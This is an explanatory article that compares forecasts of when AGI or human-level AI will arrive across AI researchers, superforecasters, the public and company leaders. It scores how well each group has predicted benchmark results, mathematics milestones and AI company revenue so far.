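Most of these forecasts were made before the rapid progress of the second half of 2026. AI authors' HLMI forecast is from October 2023, and the next survey round was in December 2024. Attendees at the summit of people who work on existential risk gave their forecasts in February 2026, and the latest Metaculus forecast that 80,000 Hours reports is from the same month. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave theirs in April and May. Among the groups compared here, only the AI Futures Project has published forecasts for a major milestone since then, and its members moved their dates much earlier.

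On May 8, three days before LEAP's Wave 8 closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, which left panelists little time to take it into account. The preview could complete software tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% reliability, slightly longer than the public's median forecast for the end of the year. Todd reports that by September models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It is unknown whether these results have changed the forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public by similar amounts.

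*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey on a related subject, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The result shows what they want to happen but not when they expect AGI, because someone could favour a slowdown whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2045.

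An Anthropic survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring timelines. It found that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The discovery question is the fairer comparison, because a programmer and a nurse asked about their own work are forecasting different things.

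This is rare evidence of how much sooner staff at a leading AI company expect very capable AI, but it covers one company at one time, so it can't show whether the gap has grown. It is also hard to reconcile with LEAP's Wave 8 in the spring, when the median member of the public didn't expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks until 2037, though that seems much easier than a Nobel-level discovery. The public may have come to expect faster progress over the summer. But 39% is still a minority, and the two surveys had different questions and respondents.

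## Which groups have forecast AI progress best so far?

AI specialists have forecast AI progress somewhat better than superforecasters, and the US public has done worst, but all three groups underestimated progress. These results cover only a few years and mostly concern test scores, so they are weak evidence about whose AGI date is right.

### Why nobody can score AGI dates yet

A forecast that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 can't be judged right or wrong in 2026, and even by 2030 there may be little evidence of which groups forecast AGI best. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and AI specialists gave 9%. If he does, the specialists will have given that outcome nine times the probability that superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome less than 1.1 times the probability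 that specialists did (99% against 91%), which is only very slight evidence in their favour.

Researchers therefore score forecasts about nearer events. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* pointed out in 2017 that its survey respondents expected many milestones within a decade, so researchers would eventually be able to check their accuracy. Political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-running study, which was a reason to doubt the forecasts. But progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been impressively regular, which suggested that AI progress might be predictable too.

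*Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article in *Asterisk* magazine, checked the survey's 32 milestones and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall. Individual forecasts could still be wrong in either direction. AI was already writing high school essays, which the researchers had expected later, but it still couldn't fold laundry or master *Angry Birds*, which they had expected by then.

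### The XPT's resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. The results that the institute published that September include four about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
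| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did better on all four, though they also gave each result less than a 50% chance. If the results were independent, the specialists' forecasts would imply a probability for all four together about 65 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts would. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The typical ratio on a single question is about three. The XPT also had few AI specialists, and only nine of them gave a date for advanced AI.

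Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's full report, also finds that both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, specialists more than superforecasters. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Specialists also expected almost twice as much carbon capture from the air as superforecasters did, and both forecasts were more than thirty times too high.

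So in both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The AI specialists may have understood their subject better, or specialists may generally expect their own field to advance quickly, an expectation that happened to be right for AI.

The XPT also compared its participants with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other extending the current trend. Across the 38 questions, individual superforecasters and specialists didn't beat either rule, though both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

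An earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives some support to the ranking on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how he collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

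### LEAP's first results

LEAP began in June 2025, so few of its questions have outcomes yet. FrontierMath, the benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is the most useful so far. In LEAP's first wave, when the best score was 19%, panelists forecast the highest score that any AI would achieve by three dates. Murphy and colleagues report the medians, and Todd gives the scores since then:

| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
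|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' median | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| US public's median | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Actual best score | About 40% | At least 94% | At least 94% |

AI reached 94% by September 2026. Because the question is about the highest score so far, that figure can't fall.

For FrontierMath scores at the end of 2025, the experts' median forecast was about 9 percentage points too low and the public's about 13. The experts' error wasn't severe, since the typical expert had given a 25% chance of a score above 41%. Their longer-term forecasts were much worse. The typical expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years before then. Superforecasters' forecasts were similar to the experts', so both groups did better than the public on FrontierMath, with no clear difference between them.

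LEAP's question about the length of software tasks also won't show whether experts or superforecasters are better at forecasting, because the medians that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for them (3.4 and 3.5 hours) are only six minutes apart. The public's median for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, which METR's measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8 had already passed.

### The mathematics problem expected in 2054

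AI researchers made one of the largest forecasting errors. According to Todd, their median date in the December 2024 ESPAI for AI solving a long-unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one by mid-2025.

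AI seems to have solved another important open problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of others. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, AI took 21 months to do what the researchers expected to take about 29 years.

A forecast with a late median still allows for early success. If the probability of success follows an exponential curve that reaches 50% after 29 years, it is about 4% after 21 months. Even good forecasters should see some of the events they give a 4% chance happen. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation here because these forecasters' colleagues also underestimated AI progress on other measures, though those measures are related.

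LEAP's panelists did a little better on a similar question in mid-2025, but the result doesn't help rank the groups because experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or higher.

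Some of the low forecasts may have reflected prize rules rather than expectations about AI. Panelists noted that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which they thought made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible whatever AI could do. A forecaster can be right about the technology and wrong about the procedure, or the reverse, as with LEAP's questions about a vote of its own panel.

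### Todd's ranking

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he suggested that what leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

That error is only a few months, but it means the forecast waiting time was off by up to a factor of three. Still, if the Navier–Stokes solution is confirmed, the AI researchers' mathematics forecast was off by a factor of about 17 in the other direction.

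Todd also cites revenue forecasts that were too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which described an unusually fast takeoff, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there haven't been any.

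Todd's ranking is useful but depends heavily on which forecasts he included. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September 4, it had been able to settle five, of which one was correct. The four misses included predictions by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Company leaders look much worse on this site than in Todd's comparison because it chooses the "loudest" predictions and gives no credit to those that come true a few months late. Five predictions are too few to rank anyone, and one of the misses was about radiologists, not AI companies.

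The order of the other groups can also change with the question. In LEAP's fifth wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' accuracy on a benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to calling superforecasters bullish on that basis. Many panelists who gave early dates thought the benchmark favoured AI, partly because it tests several systems every two weeks, so one might eventually succeed by chance. A superforecaster could therefore get credit for predicting fast progress while believing that the result meant little.

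Todd also took part in the contest he is scoring. In March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and in August he joined LEAP. He acknowledges two clear misses among his formal forecasts, both of which predicted much slower progress than occurred, but another scorer might weigh the questions differently or catch mistakes. For example, Todd dates his 32% forecast for FrontierMath to the end of 2026 and calls it more bullish than most. LEAP asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030, so he probably means the end of 2025, for which the experts' median forecast was almost the same as his.

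The outcomes are not independent, because faster progress in AI can raise mathematics scores, programming scores and company revenue together. Todd thinks his early forecasts were too slow mainly because he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Anyone who correctly guessed that it would last could have done well on a dozen questions because of that one guess.

### Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030

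Good results on benchmarks also come from a group with very early dates. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey of 421 people that ran from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025. The organisers recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter about AI, and half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

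| | Value shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; an expert reference solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
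| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact, and the median for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Revenue was the biggest surprise, although the starting figure was somewhat out of date. Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, compared with 58% for revenue.

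The median FrontierMath forecast was close partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high afterwards. Combining the early and late answers gave a median of 40%.

This also complicates a comparison with LEAP's experts, whose median of 31% was further from the result even though they answered about six months later. People who took the earlier survey after the announcement saw OpenAI's figure of 24% as the starting score, while LEAP's experts saw 19%, from Epoch AI's own tests, which probably led them to make lower forecasts.

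Scoring the forecasts also took some judgment. One question was whether OpenAI would report a "high" level of risk from chemical, biological and similar threats. Binksmith and colleagues said in May 2025 that they wouldn't be able to resolve it because OpenAI had changed its categories. Epoch AI counts it as a "yes" in its review. The median respondent had given that outcome a 30% chance.

### How much should a good record count?

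In this survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the others, but their short-run forecasts weren't more accurate. Epoch AI gives their average forecasting score on the AI research benchmarks as −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people with later dates. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and chance could easily explain the difference between the averages (p = 0.39). Similarly, XPT participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

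One reason is that people can expect similar progress on benchmarks but disagree about what it means for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who had a median AGI date of around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil puts less weight on benchmarks as a sign that AI is close to doing everything people can do, but he doesn't necessarily expect slower progress on them.

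How much fast benchmark progress should raise someone's probability of early AGI depends on why they think AGI might be late. Suppose they consider early and late AGI equally likely, and think fast benchmark progress would have a 60% chance if AGI is coming early. If late AGI would mean slow progress on everything, fast benchmark progress might have only a 20% chance if AGI is late. Seeing it should then raise their probability of early AGI from 50% to 75% (60 ÷ 80). But AGI could also be late because benchmarks leave out much of what jobs require. Fast benchmark progress would then be just as likely as with early AGI, so their probability should stay at 50%. Someone who finds these two reasons for late AGI equally plausible should end up at 60%.

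There is still a good case for giving the record some weight, because it is the only direct test that any group's expectations about AI have faced, and most of the wrong forecasts underestimated progress. If a group based its AGI date on the same view of progress as its benchmark forecasts, the errors in those forecasts are a reason to move the date earlier. This applies as much to AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics as to superforecasters' forecasts in the XPT.

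The group with the best forecasting record so far may not have the most reliable AGI date. Zhang and colleagues warn that leading experts in a field aren't necessarily its best forecasters, and that long-term outcomes are especially hard to predict. Giving more weight to people with good records can make short-run forecasts much more accurate, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls extending such methods to distant events an open problem. The paper recommends forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

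Until such records exist, the reasons behind a date probably matter more than the group it came from. A panelist who chose 2050 because they expected AI to score 55% on FrontierMath in 2027 should now give an earlier date, but a mathematics score gives much less reason to revise to someone who chose 2050 because they expect AI to struggle with long, messy projects at work.
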